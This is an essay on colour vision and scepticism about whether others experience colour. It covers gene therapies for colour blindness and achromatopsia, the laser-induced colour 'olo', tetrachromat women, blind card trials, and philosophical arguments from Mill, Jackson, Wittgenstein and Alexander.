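*Testing Vision Is Not Testing For Vision* goes further and denies that the team had shown that the monkeys gained new colour vision. It argues that the team presented no evidence that the brain interpreted signals from the treated cones differently from before. The cones may still have worked as M cones, only with a better response to long wavelengths. In that case both red and green dots could look speckled beside grey ones, and the monkeys could find either without being able to tell red from green.

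Cornelissen and Brenner proposed training a monkey to distinguish red discs from green ones, and their simulations suggested that adding pigment to some cones would not be enough for a monkey to pass this test. The treated monkeys came some way towards passing such a test, since National Geographic reports that they could pick out blue-green dots on a red-violet background. Even passing it fully might not show that a monkey had a new colour experience, because the virus reached only part of the retina. The monkey could compare how a disc looked through the treated and untreated parts, much as Maxwell's Mr X identified colours by looking through two pieces of glass.

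### People whose cones began to work

People with congenital achromatopsia can say what a treatment has changed. In *Seeing color following gene augmentation therapy in achromatopsia*, McKyton, Marks Ohana and colleagues (2023) studied four patients with a faulty CNGA3 gene, one of two genes that encode the channel in the cone's membrane. Surgeons had delivered a working copy of the gene to one eye of each patient, so the patients could compare their two eyes.

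Standard colour tests found no improvement. But Ayelet McKyton told DeMarco, in *Restoring color vision with gene therapy*, that a few months after treatment one patient sent her a photograph of a bedspread with red flowers and wrote, "Wow, this looks glowing. Can you tell me what color it is?" Another patient said that red seemed to be on a different level from the rest of the screen, "like a different dimension".

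The team designed three tests around these descriptions. It first measured how light different colours looked, because red looks very dark to people who see only with rods, and working cones might only have made it look lighter. Red did become lighter for a seven-year-old child, but not for the three adults. The patients then looked for a coloured stripe among grey stripes of varying lightness. They could find a red stripe with the treated eye but not the other. Two of the four could find only red, one could also find yellow, and one could find red, yellow and cyan.

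In the last test, the patients searched for a red circle among grey ones. A trichromat spots the red circle at once, however many grey ones surround it. The patients were slow, and they took longer when there were more circles. So whatever red looked like to them, it did not stand out as it does for trichromats.

Knowing which eye the surgeons had treated might have affected what the patients said about it, but hoping for an improvement would not have helped them find a stripe. Since red looked no lighter to the adults, the glow was probably a new kind of experience for them. It is less clear that the glow was an experience of colour, because the stripe task tested only whether patients could find each colour among greys. Someone who saw the same glow in red, yellow and cyan would have passed. McKyton told DeMarco that the team did not yet know whether the patients could tell colours from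 one another.

Red changed most because rods respond least to long wavelengths, so the cones are most likely to contribute something different when an object is red. According to ScienceAlert, active rods may also have interfered with the cones' signals at other wavelengths.

The patients' brains may also have been unprepared to use the new signals. The biologist Michael Hoffmann and others scanned 17 people with achromatopsia and found no response in the part of the visual cortex that normally serves the centre of the retina. That part looked like the cortex of people born blind. McKyton's patients took the tests between one and three years after treatment, and Medical Xpress (2023) reports little sign that their brains had adapted. The child improved more than the adults, which fits the idea that early treatment works better, but one child is very little evidence. In *A demonstration of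 cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia*, two of four treated children aged 10 to 15 showed strong evidence of new cone signals in the visual cortex.

Larger trials have been disappointing. One gave 23 people a working copy of CNGB3, the other channel gene. *Gene Therapy for Achromatopsia*, a 2024 review, reports that 21 of the 23 scored better on questionnaires about their vision and quality of life, but only six showed any improvement in colour vision. A 2025 review, *Current clinical applications of AAV-mediated gene therapy*, found no consistent sign of benefit in that trial. In two other trials, neither sharpness of vision nor sensitivity to bright light improved enough to matter to patients.

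The most useful evidence would come from an adult human dichromat who gained a third cone type, as the monkeys Dalton and Sam did, and could describe any change in experience. But *Dyschromatopsia*, a 2024 review, reports that red-green colour blindness still has no effective treatment.

### A colour called olo

Controlling which cones receive light can also produce a new signal, without changing the pigments. No ordinary light can stimulate only the M cones, because the other types respond to the same wavelengths. In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025) tried to stimulate only the M cones with a laser, and named the resulting colour "olo".

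The team first mapped between 1,000 and 2,000 cones in each participant's retina and identified the type of each one. Then an infrared camera tracked the eye's movements while a laser aimed 100,000 tiny pulses a second at individual cones. The participant saw a coloured square 0.9° wide, slightly to one side of the point they were looking at. The team estimates that only a third of the light that cones absorbed went to the intended ones.

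Five people with normal colour vision tried to match olo to an adjustable light, to test whether olo lay outside the normal range of colours. They saw the two in turn at the same place. The adjustable light was nearly pure, so it was as saturated as any ordinary light can be, but every participant still had to make olo less vivid by adding white before it matched the light, at a wavelength between 501 and 512 nanometres.

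Suppose, in invented numbers, that the matching light produces responses of 30 in the L cones, 60 in the M cones and 15 in the S cones, and that the participant has added white worth 10 in each. Olo must then have produced the difference:

| | L | M | S | M cones' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching light | 30 | 60 | 15 | 57% |
| White added to olo | 10 | 10 | 10 | 33% |
| Olo | 20 | 50 | 5 | 67% |

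A perfect version of olo would have an M share of 100%. The real one in this example has a much lower share, but it is still higher than the pure light can produce.

In some trials, the experimenters deliberately aimed each pulse two cones away from its target, and the square looked close to the laser's ordinary colour. In another experiment, the same green laser produced both a red line and an olo background, and participants had to say which way the line was tilted. They did well when the aim was accurate and did no better than guessing when it wasn't. Three of the five participants had co-written the paper, but they did not know which kind of trial they were seeing.

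So olo is a colour experience that no ordinary light produces in the same conditions. Whether it is a new colour depends on what counts as one. Participants called it "teal", "green" or "blue-greenish", and gave it the maximum saturation of 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for pure lights of the same hue. Thompson (1992), in *Novel Colours*, reserves the term for hues that are neither reddish, greenish, yellowish nor bluish, which would exclude olo. Macpherson, in *Novel Colour Experiences and Their Implications*, is more generous. She counts "hyperbolic" colours, which look more saturated than any surface can, and olo seems to be one of these. (Her formal definition asks for new hues, so it fits such colours awkwardly.)

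Some people had probably seen something like olo before. Looking at a strong red light makes the L cones less sensitive, so a green light seen just afterwards looks unusually vivid. But this effect fades quickly and is hard to measure, whereas Fong and colleagues could show olo repeatedly and measure it.

The match shows the hue of olo diluted with white. Adding white to a light can change its hue slightly, so pure olo might differ a little. Arkenberg, in *How do you Grue?!*, also points out that standard colour measurement deals with light falling on a region of the retina, not on selected cones. That may be a reason to treat olo's exact coordinates with caution, but it doesn't explain why everyone had to add white.

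Olo shows that a signal the brain has never received can produce an experience the person has never had. But these participants already had a red-green channel, and the laser only pushed it further than usual. A dichromat who gained a third cone type would need a new dimension of colour, which is a much larger change. Fong and colleagues suggest studying this by using their laser to stimulate some of a colour-blind person's cones as if they contained the missing pigment, and then asking what the person saw. They note that the monkey experiment could never reveal what the monkeys saw.

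### Women with four types of cone

A few people may have an extra dimension of colour vision. A woman who carries a gene for anomalous trichromacy can have the three normal cone types and a fourth with shifted sensitivity. In 2010 Gabriele Jordan and others tested 24 such women by showing them three lights at a time and asking them to find the odd one out. Two of the lights were pure orange, and the third was a mixture of red and green that a trichromat cannot tell from the orange. One woman, known as cDa29, picked out the mixture quickly and reliably. The other 23 gave no clear sign of using their fourth cone type. *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision*, a 2026 review, suggests that the cortex usually does not turn the extra signal into a new colour channel.

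cDa29 might see the odd light as a hue that trichromats never see, or she might see only finer shades of familiar hues. The philosopher C. L. Hardin, who thinks a new hue unlikely, complained that nobody had asked her how the light looked.

In *What is it like to be a tetrachromat?*, Newall (2025) argues that the pure orange light must have looked a new hue to cDa29, one outside the series that runs from red through orange and yellow to green. A mixture of red and green light passes through every hue in that series as the proportions change. If the pure orange light had looked any familiar orange to cDa29, some mixture should therefore have matched it, but none did.

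The olo experiment suggests a simpler explanation. Olo also failed to match any pure light, and the difference was in saturation. The orange light might likewise have had a familiar hue but looked stronger or paler than the mixtures. In 1993 Jordan and John Mollon asked women why they had rejected similar matches. One said the mixture was "the wrong kind of orange" and looked "rather pink" when she added more red. Newall thinks these women were using "orange" for a hue the rest of us have never seen. But pink is a pale red, so the remark fits a difference in saturation at least as well.

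A better argument for a new dimension is that four cone types can supply four independent signals, while familiar colours vary in only three ways: hue, saturation and lightness. If appearance changes smoothly with the signals, three dimensions can't give every combination of signals its own appearance, so some lights with different signals would look the same. Somebody who could distinguish every combination would therefore need a fourth way for colours to differ. However, the tests that cDa29 passed used a narrow range of lights, and three dimensions may have been enough to make those lights look different.

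Other women with the genes for four cone types describe what they see in ordinary colour words. The painter Concetta Antico says she sees lilacs, violets and emeralds where other people see grey, and the writer Maureen Seaberg reports forty shades of green in a blade of grass. Newall replies that they learned colour words from trichromats and would naturally apply them to whatever they see. That is true, but it means their descriptions are not evidence for or against their having new colour experiences.

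Antico's paintings are also weak evidence of a new colour experience, although she says she paints exactly what she sees. Jordan and Mollon point out that a faithful painting should reproduce the extra colour differences, and trichromats would miss them in the paint just as they do in the world. The unusual colours that trichromats notice in her work must therefore come from her style or from deliberately translating those differences into colours trichromats can distinguish.

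Macpherson describes a third possibility, based on Byrne and Hilbert's revised reduction view. If a dichromat sees a satsuma as yellowish without seeing which yellowish hue it is, trichromats may likewise see only that it is orange, while cDa29 sees which orange it is. She would then see colours that we do not, but they would be more specific versions of ours, and neither she nor we would be mistaken about the satsuma.

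A researcher could make progress without relying on colour words by asking cDa29 to rate the differences between many lights and mapping her ratings, as Bosten and colleagues did with their green paints. If mapping her ratings required a fourth dimension that other people's maps lacked, we could no longer adequately describe what she sees as finer shades of familiar colours. Trichromats still could not learn from the map what the extra dimension looks like.

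## Can a sceptic verify that other people experience colour?

Trichromats can't see whatever extra colours cDa29 may see, just as a protanope can't see other people's reds and greens. Suppose two cards look the same to a protanope, but other people tell him that one is red and the other green. He suspects that they are only repeating what they learned as children. He doesn't have to take their word for it, because he can test whether they can tell the cards apart.

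### A blind trial

The sceptic first needs his own way of knowing which card is which. A spectrometer, which measures how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength, gives him numbers he can read as well as anyone. He measures a stack of cards, half of them red and half green, and writes R or G on the back of each. The stack includes light and dark cards of both colours so that nobody can go by brightness, which is also why Ishihara varied his dots. He shows every card behind the same pane of glass so that nobody can go by texture or shine.

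The sceptic shuffles the stack, draws a card without looking at the back, and asks a witness whether it is red or green. He turns the card over only after writing down the answer. His colour blindness is useful here, because he can't give away an answer he doesn't know. He then returns the card and shuffles again, so that each draw is equally likely to be red or green whatever came before. (If he worked through ten red and ten green cards without returning them, a witness who knew the numbers would be more than five times as likely to guess the whole sequence.)

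Twenty draws have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of answers, so a witness who guesses has about one chance in a million of getting them all right. A slip or two would not ruin the result:

| Correct answers out of 20 | Chance of doing at least this well by guessing |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 19 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 18 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 15 | 1 in 48 |

The sceptic should test several witnesses and keep them apart so they can't copy one another. He should also take the test himself, with somebody else showing the cards. If he does well too, the cards must differ in some way he can detect, and he has to correct this before he can learn anything about red and green from the witnesses' scores.

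The odds in the table apply only to guessing. If the sceptic thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the witnesses have a hidden signal, another hundred cards will not reassure him. He needs better precautions, such as picking strangers in the street as witnesses.

In a simpler version, the sceptic holds a red ball and a green ball behind his back, shows one, hides it, and then shows either the same ball or the other. The witness says whether he switched. Cryptographers use this game to explain zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. After 20 correct answers the sceptic knows that the balls differ, but not which one people call red or what red looks like to them.

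### What a perfect score leaves open

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, the philosopher Frank Jackson (1982) imagines a similar trial in which ordinary trichromats are the ones who miss something. A man called Fred sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups. If someone blindfolds him, shuffles the tomatoes and removes the blindfold, he sorts them into the same groups again. Fred says that the groups look as different to him as yellow and blue, and his eyes separate two bands of wavelengths that other people's eyes do not. Jackson thinks we should admit that Fred sees a colour we can't. Otherwise we would be like the blind community in H. G. Wells's story "The Country of the Blind", who regard a sighted man's ability to avoid ditches as only a knack.

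The sceptic can reply that his spectrometer would also get 20 out of 20, and nobody thinks it experiences red. Some blindsight patients can tell wavelengths apart while denying that they see anything. Sorting the cards correctly therefore doesn't prove that someone experiences colour.

A calculation shows how far the trial should change the sceptic's mind. Suppose he begins almost certain that a witness is guessing, and divides the remaining 2% equally between two other possibilities (the starting figures are invented):

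| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of 20 out of 20 | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The witness is guessing | 98% | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.005% |
| The witness detects a difference without experiencing colour | 1% | Certain | 50% |
| The witness detects a difference and experiences colour | 1% | Certain | 50% |

To get the last column, he multiplies each starting probability by the chance of a perfect score, then scales the results so they add up to 100%. The trial practically eliminates guessing, and colour experience becomes much more likely than he first thought. But the last two possibilities are still equally likely, and would be even after a million cards, because both predict perfect scores. A sceptic who initially thought the second possibility 99 times as likely as the third would still think so after the trial.

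Enough knowledge of the witness's brain might decide between them. In 1982 Jackson thought that even complete physical knowledge of Fred would not tell us what his extra colour was like, and concluded that physical science leaves something out. He later rejected this argument in *Postscript on Qualia* and held that someone who knew enough about the physical world could in principle deduce the redness of red. Nobody knows how to do this, so for now the sceptic has to rely on more general arguments.

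### Arguing from blue and yellow

The sceptic can tell a blue card from a yellow one, and he knows from his own case that they look different to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* quotes John Stuart Mill, who argued from such knowledge that other people have minds, because they have bodies like his and behave in ways that feelings cause in his own case. The sceptic can likewise argue that red and green probably look different to the witnesses, because they sort red from green as he sorts blue from yellow.

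The colour-blind sceptic has to be careful about which of his abilities he compares with those of his witnesses. He might manage to sort reds from greens by looking through a red glass, as Maxwell's Mr X did, but he would then be working out the answer without seeing the hues. One way to check whether a witness is doing the same is to measure speed. If a red card among a hundred green ones catches the witness's eye as fast as a blue card among yellow ones catches the sceptic's, the witness probably isn't working it out.

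Critics of the argument from analogy object that it generalises from a single case. Philosophy Talk's *The Problem of Other Minds* compares this to seeing a box of tissues on the front seat of one of the two hundred cars on a road and concluding that all the others have one too. The philosopher A. J. Ayer replied that each of us has observed the link between mind and behaviour countless times. But all those observations are of one person, so the argument still generalises from a single case.

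Alec Hyslop improves the argument by starting from the brain. He points out that similar behaviour can have different causes, but similar causes should have similar effects. If certain physical states produce my experiences, the same states should produce similar experiences in you. This gives the sceptic a good reason to believe that the witnesses experience blue and yellow, because his S cones and yellow-blue channel are much like theirs. But he has no working red-green channel to compare with theirs, so he has to assume that, since his yellow-blue channel contributes to experience, their red-green channel does too. That assumption is reasonable, but it goes beyond anything he can observe in himself.

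He also can't check the conclusion. Ayer wrote that telepathy would be "no better than the telephone", because if I had your experience it would be mine. Surgery would have the same limitation. Jackson imagines that after Fred's death surgeons transplant his optical system into someone else, and people say that they will at last know what the extra colour was like. The recipient would learn what his own new experience is like, but he would still have to infer that Fred's had been the same.

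### Experience as the best explanation

Many philosophers prefer to infer other people's experiences the way physicists infer electrons, which nobody can see but which explain what we do see. Robert Pargetter argued in 1984 that other minds explain people's behaviour better than the alternatives do, such as that God controls everyone else's movements. The colour sceptic must explain a few perfect test scores and also why people who have never met agree that orange looks a little like red and a little like yellow, and that some reds contain no trace of yellow or blue. They could hardly have coordinated a hoax, and the simplest explanation seems to be that they see the colours they describe.

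But cones and nerve cells may explain the witnesses' agreement just as well. A physiologist could in principle trace the whole route from a red card to the spoken word "red" without mentioning experience. If the experience is part of that brain activity, the physiologist has described it under another name, and evidence for the activity is evidence for the experience. If it is something extra that has no effect on the brain, as Jackson believed in 1982, it doesn't explain anything the witnesses do.

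Jackson thought we could still infer such experiences. When he reads in *The Times* that the football team Spurs won, he has excellent evidence that *The Telegraph* reports the win too, though neither paper copies the other. He reasons from one report back to the match, then forward to the other report. He argued that we can likewise reason from people's behaviour back to their brains, then forward to their experiences.

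Jackson conceded that this chain might seem more doubtful than the one about newspapers. One reason is that we have often seen two papers report the same match, whereas each of us has observed brain activity and experience together only in our own case. So this argument too depends on analogy with oneself. Andrew Melnyk makes a similar point about best explanation in general, and suggests that a full answer to the problem of other minds may have to combine several approaches.

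### Differences that nobody could detect

The logical positivists, philosophers active between the world wars, held that a claim is meaningless if no possible observation could count for or against it. On this view, known as verificationism, it makes no sense for the sceptic to wonder whether the witnesses *really* experience red once they have passed every conceivable test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on inverted qualia describes a related position, the Frege-Schlick view, which allows comparisons between one person's experiences but not between two people's.

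The history of colour blindness is a reason not to apply this idea too quickly. Bennett (2001), in *Two chapters on Issues in Empiricism*, points out that an object's colour affects almost nothing except how the object looks. A ball's shape affects how it rolls and what dent it leaves in wax, but its redness has no comparable effects. People can therefore go their whole lives without discovering that they are colour-blind, whereas it is hard to imagine someone not noticing that they couldn't tell large things from small ones. Bennett dates the first record of colour blindness to Dalton's report of 1794. Scott described it earlier, in 1778, but colour-blind people had presumably existed for thousands of years before either report.

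A real difference between people can escape everyone's notice for a very long time. A verificationist can accept this, because verificationism applies only to differences that no test could reveal. Dichromacy was always detectable, even before anyone had devised a test for it.

Sydney Shoemaker tried to show that people's colour experiences could differ without anyone knowing. His argument begins with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a man who says one day that everything red looks blue to him and everything blue looks red. Anyone would understand this complaint. Suppose the man then learns to call blood "red" again, though he remembers that it used to look different, and later forgets even that. He now behaves exactly as he did before the change, but red things still look to him the way blue things used to, and blue things the way red things did. If this could happen to an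 adult, Shoemaker argues, someone could be like that from birth, and nobody would ever know.

Daniel Dennett and others question the middle of the story. Once the man uses colour words as he used to, perhaps only his memory of the old colours is wrong, and once he forgets them, perhaps nothing is exchanged any more. No evidence would favour either this description or Shoemaker's, so a verificationist will say there is no real difference between the two. Shoemaker's argument will therefore persuade mainly people who already think such a difference could exist without evidence.

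People with one colour-blind eye provide a less fanciful objection. Wendy Chapman can compare what she sees with her colour-blind eye and with her normal one, and even the Frege-Schlick view allows that comparison, because both experiences are hers. If one person had only her colour-blind vision and another had only her normal vision, it would be odd for the difference to stop making sense merely because nobody could compare the two.

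### Agreement in the use of colour words

Wittgenstein distinguished between a symptom and a criterion. A falling barometer is a symptom of rain, because we have learned from observation that the two go together. Drops of water falling from the clouds are a criterion, because they are part of what we mean by "rain". Some of Wittgenstein's followers treat behaviour as a criterion of experience rather than a symptom. On this view, people who sort the cards correctly and agree with one another in using "red" meet our ordinary standard for seeing red, and a sceptic who grants all this but still doubts that they see red has changed the meaning of the words.

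Wittgenstein also denied that "red" could get its meaning from something that only the speaker can inspect. If it did, there would be no difference between using the word correctly and only seeming to. He wrote that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and that it then makes no sense to talk about being right.

Agreement in colour names alone would be a poor criterion for colour experience, because Knut Nordby memorised the colours of his clothes and many dichromats name colours nearly as well as trichromats. Followers of Wittgenstein can answer that using a colour word involves more than saying it at the right moment. Nordby could not have picked out the red cards in the blind trial, so he did not use "red" as other people do.

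Even the blind trial might not satisfy Wittgenstein, though. In *Remarks on Colour*, partly reproduced in Impossible Objects Marfa's *Copying Wittengenstein's Remarks in Remarks on Colour*, he imagines a tribe of colour-blind people, who would not have our colour concepts. He then imagines people who consistently use the expression "reddish-green" and have abilities we lack. He says we would still not have to admit that they see colours we don't, because we have no agreed criterion for what counts as a colour "unless it is one of our colours".

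Jackson reaches the opposite verdict about Fred, who is much like Wittgenstein's imaginary people. If Wittgenstein is right, the colour-blind tribe could watch trichromats pass the trial and would have to admit that they can detect something, but could reasonably refuse to call it a colour. *Wittgenstein on Colour* (Silva, 2016) reviews a collection of essays in which Martin Kusch concludes that colour-blind people's vision need not be deficient and may just organise colours differently. That may be fair to their concepts, but protanopes still fail the card test that trichromats pass.

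Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor objected in 1965 that the appeal to criteria overlooks another way to justify a claim about someone's mind. They argued that children learn to explain what people do by their thoughts and feelings, and that such explanations can be justified by their simplicity and predictive success, as theories about unseen particles are. If so, the sceptic is doubting a theory rather than misusing a word, and he can ask whether another theory would explain people's behaviour equally well.

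Crispin Wright and John McDowell both defend criteria but disagree about how much certainty they provide. Wright holds that meeting the criteria makes it reasonable to say that someone is in pain, but that later evidence can overturn the claim. McDowell holds that if the person was pretending, the criteria were never met, and that when the pain is genuine, we can simply see in the person's face that they are suffering. McDowell's view is harder to apply to colour, because seeing red has no characteristic expression. The witnesses in the trial look much the same whichever card is in front of them.

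### Three ways to doubt the colours of things

So far the sceptic has doubted other people's colour experience but not the cards. Colour can also raise doubts about objects, and Pritchard and Ranalli distinguish three forms of such doubt in *Colour, Scepticism and Epistemology*.

The Pyrrhonists, sceptics of the ancient world, sought peace of mind by suspending judgement. They would note that an apple can look red to one person and green to another, for instance because one of them is colour-blind. If neither person has better evidence, they would argue, we should not say that the apple is red or that it isn't. The blind trial partly answers this argument, because when two people disagree about whether two cards differ, the one who passes has better evidence than the one who fails. But the spectrometer measures only wavelengths, so it can't show whether either person sees the apple's real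 colour.

This argument also conflicts with the other sceptic's doubts. Its premise is that the apple looks different to different people, which nobody could know if other people's experiences were entirely hidden. A thorough sceptic can say only that it *might* look different.

Doubt about the external world goes further. Many scientists and philosophers think that colours exist only in the mind. The eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley argued the same of shape, because we can't conceive of either apart from perception. On this view we perceive only our own ideas, including those of cards, spectrometers and witnesses, so no experiment could remove the doubt. Bennett's contrast gives some reason to treat colour and shape differently, since a ball's shape affects other objects in many ways and its colour affects hardly any, but Berkeley would reply that those other objects are ideas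 too.

The third doubt concerns acquaintance, which means knowing what something is like rather than knowing facts about it. Mark Johnston asks us to imagine a brain in a vat, to which a computer gives the same experiences that a person has when looking at a tomato. The brain is not acquainted with any tomato's colour. If the person's experience is of the same kind, Johnston argues, it doesn't acquaint the person with the colour either. He once spent five days with his eyes bandaged, longing for contact with visible things and not just information about them, and he found it depressing to conclude that he could not have that contact even with the bandages off. If he is right, trichromats know what their own experience of a tomato is like, but they are no better acquainted with the tomato's colour than the protanope is.

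Disjunctivists reply that seeing a tomato and hallucinating one are different kinds of experience, even if the person can't tell them apart. On this view, someone who sees the tomato can be in direct contact with its colour, although the brain in the vat is not. Pritchard and Ranalli suggest that this might answer all three doubts, but they call the view radical and highly controversial. It would also do little to help the protanope, who wants to know about other people's experiences of colour as well as his own.

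### Equal scores and different experiences

People outside academic philosophy also argue about whether tests reveal experience. One online discussion was about missing qualia. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or coffee smells. The first contributor gave colour blindness as an example of a deficiency that the Ishihara plates demonstrate objectively. Another example was people who cannot form mental images and may think "the mind's eye" is a figure of speech until they learn that others really do picture things.

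A colour-blind reader objected that failing the tests did not mean he lacked any qualia. He said his experiences of red and green were quite distinct, and his usual difficulty was knowing which of the two he was looking at. He once saw the word "GREEN" in what he knew must be red letters, but they looked bright green. They turned red when he moved closer and green again when he moved back. At distances in between, parts of the letters changed colour one at a time.

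The reader did not say whether he was a dichromat or an anomalous trichromat. His story fits experimental findings about size, because moving closer makes the letters larger in his view and easier to judge. It may also show expectation filling in a colour when the signal is weak. Either way, he is right that the plates objectively demonstrate only a failure to discriminate.

Another contributor described learning to see depth by combining the views from both eyes, which brought an experience of depth they could not remember having before. But some other people reportedly had different experiences despite getting the same score on depth perception tests, with one person seeing depth and another not.

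If that is true, a depth test can't measure the experience of depth, even if it measures the skill accurately. The evidence is weak because it comes from one contributor's account of conversations with others, who admitted that the two groups might be describing the same thing differently. A better study would match people on several depth tests and then test whether their descriptions predicted any further difference in performance. If they did, the original tests had failed to measure part of the skill; otherwise, researchers would have only the descriptions as evidence.

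### Could any test detect experience itself?

An Ishihara plate works because the examiner knows from the inks what the number is, and because a person who can't tell the inks' colours apart can't read it. To test for colour experience in the same way, researchers would need a task that nobody could do without that experience. To check that the test worked, they would also need an independent way to find out who had colour experience.

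People's talk about experience might show that they have it. They describe the redness of red at length, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that beings without experience would be extremely unlikely to do so. In *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that they would. He imagines philosophical zombies, beings with all our abilities but no experience, without assuming at the start that they talk about experience. He then asks what one would say if it were shown a rose and asked how it knew the rose was red.

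The zombie would have to say that it had received some visual information and judged from this that the rose was red. It could not describe its photoreceptors, since most people know nothing about theirs, and it would not say that its mouth had moved by itself, because like us it can tell deliberate speech from a spasm. The information must be something like a picture, with a colour at every point, because the zombie can draw the rose's petals and the bend in its stem, which it could not do from a sentence such as "there is a red rose".

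Alexander then asks how the picture could represent colour. If each point came with a set of numbers, as in a computer image, the zombie would have to work through them slowly, as we would. But it recognises a scene in a tenth of a second, so each point must give it an immediate sense of the right colour, which it can't break down. Alexander says the zombie's description of this would be hard to distinguish from a person's talk about the mysterious redness of red.

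The argument makes it plausible that a zombie would call colours simple and impossible to describe. It is less clear that the zombie would also say there was something it was like to see them. People can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, often without being able to say how they know, but few find that the error has a mysterious quality. Alexander himself says that the argument confuses him and that it still doesn't explain why we so obviously do have experiences.

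If Alexander is right, no questionnaire could establish from scratch that a being experiences colour. Reports can still reveal differences between people whom we already believe to have experiences. Blindsight suggests that the human ability to discriminate does not automatically produce a report of experience. Something more must happen in the brain when a person looks at a card and says that it looks red. Researchers can look for that process and might one day detect it in a scan. The sceptic could then ask whether the process always comes with an experience, and researchers would again have to rely on analogy or inference to the best explanation.
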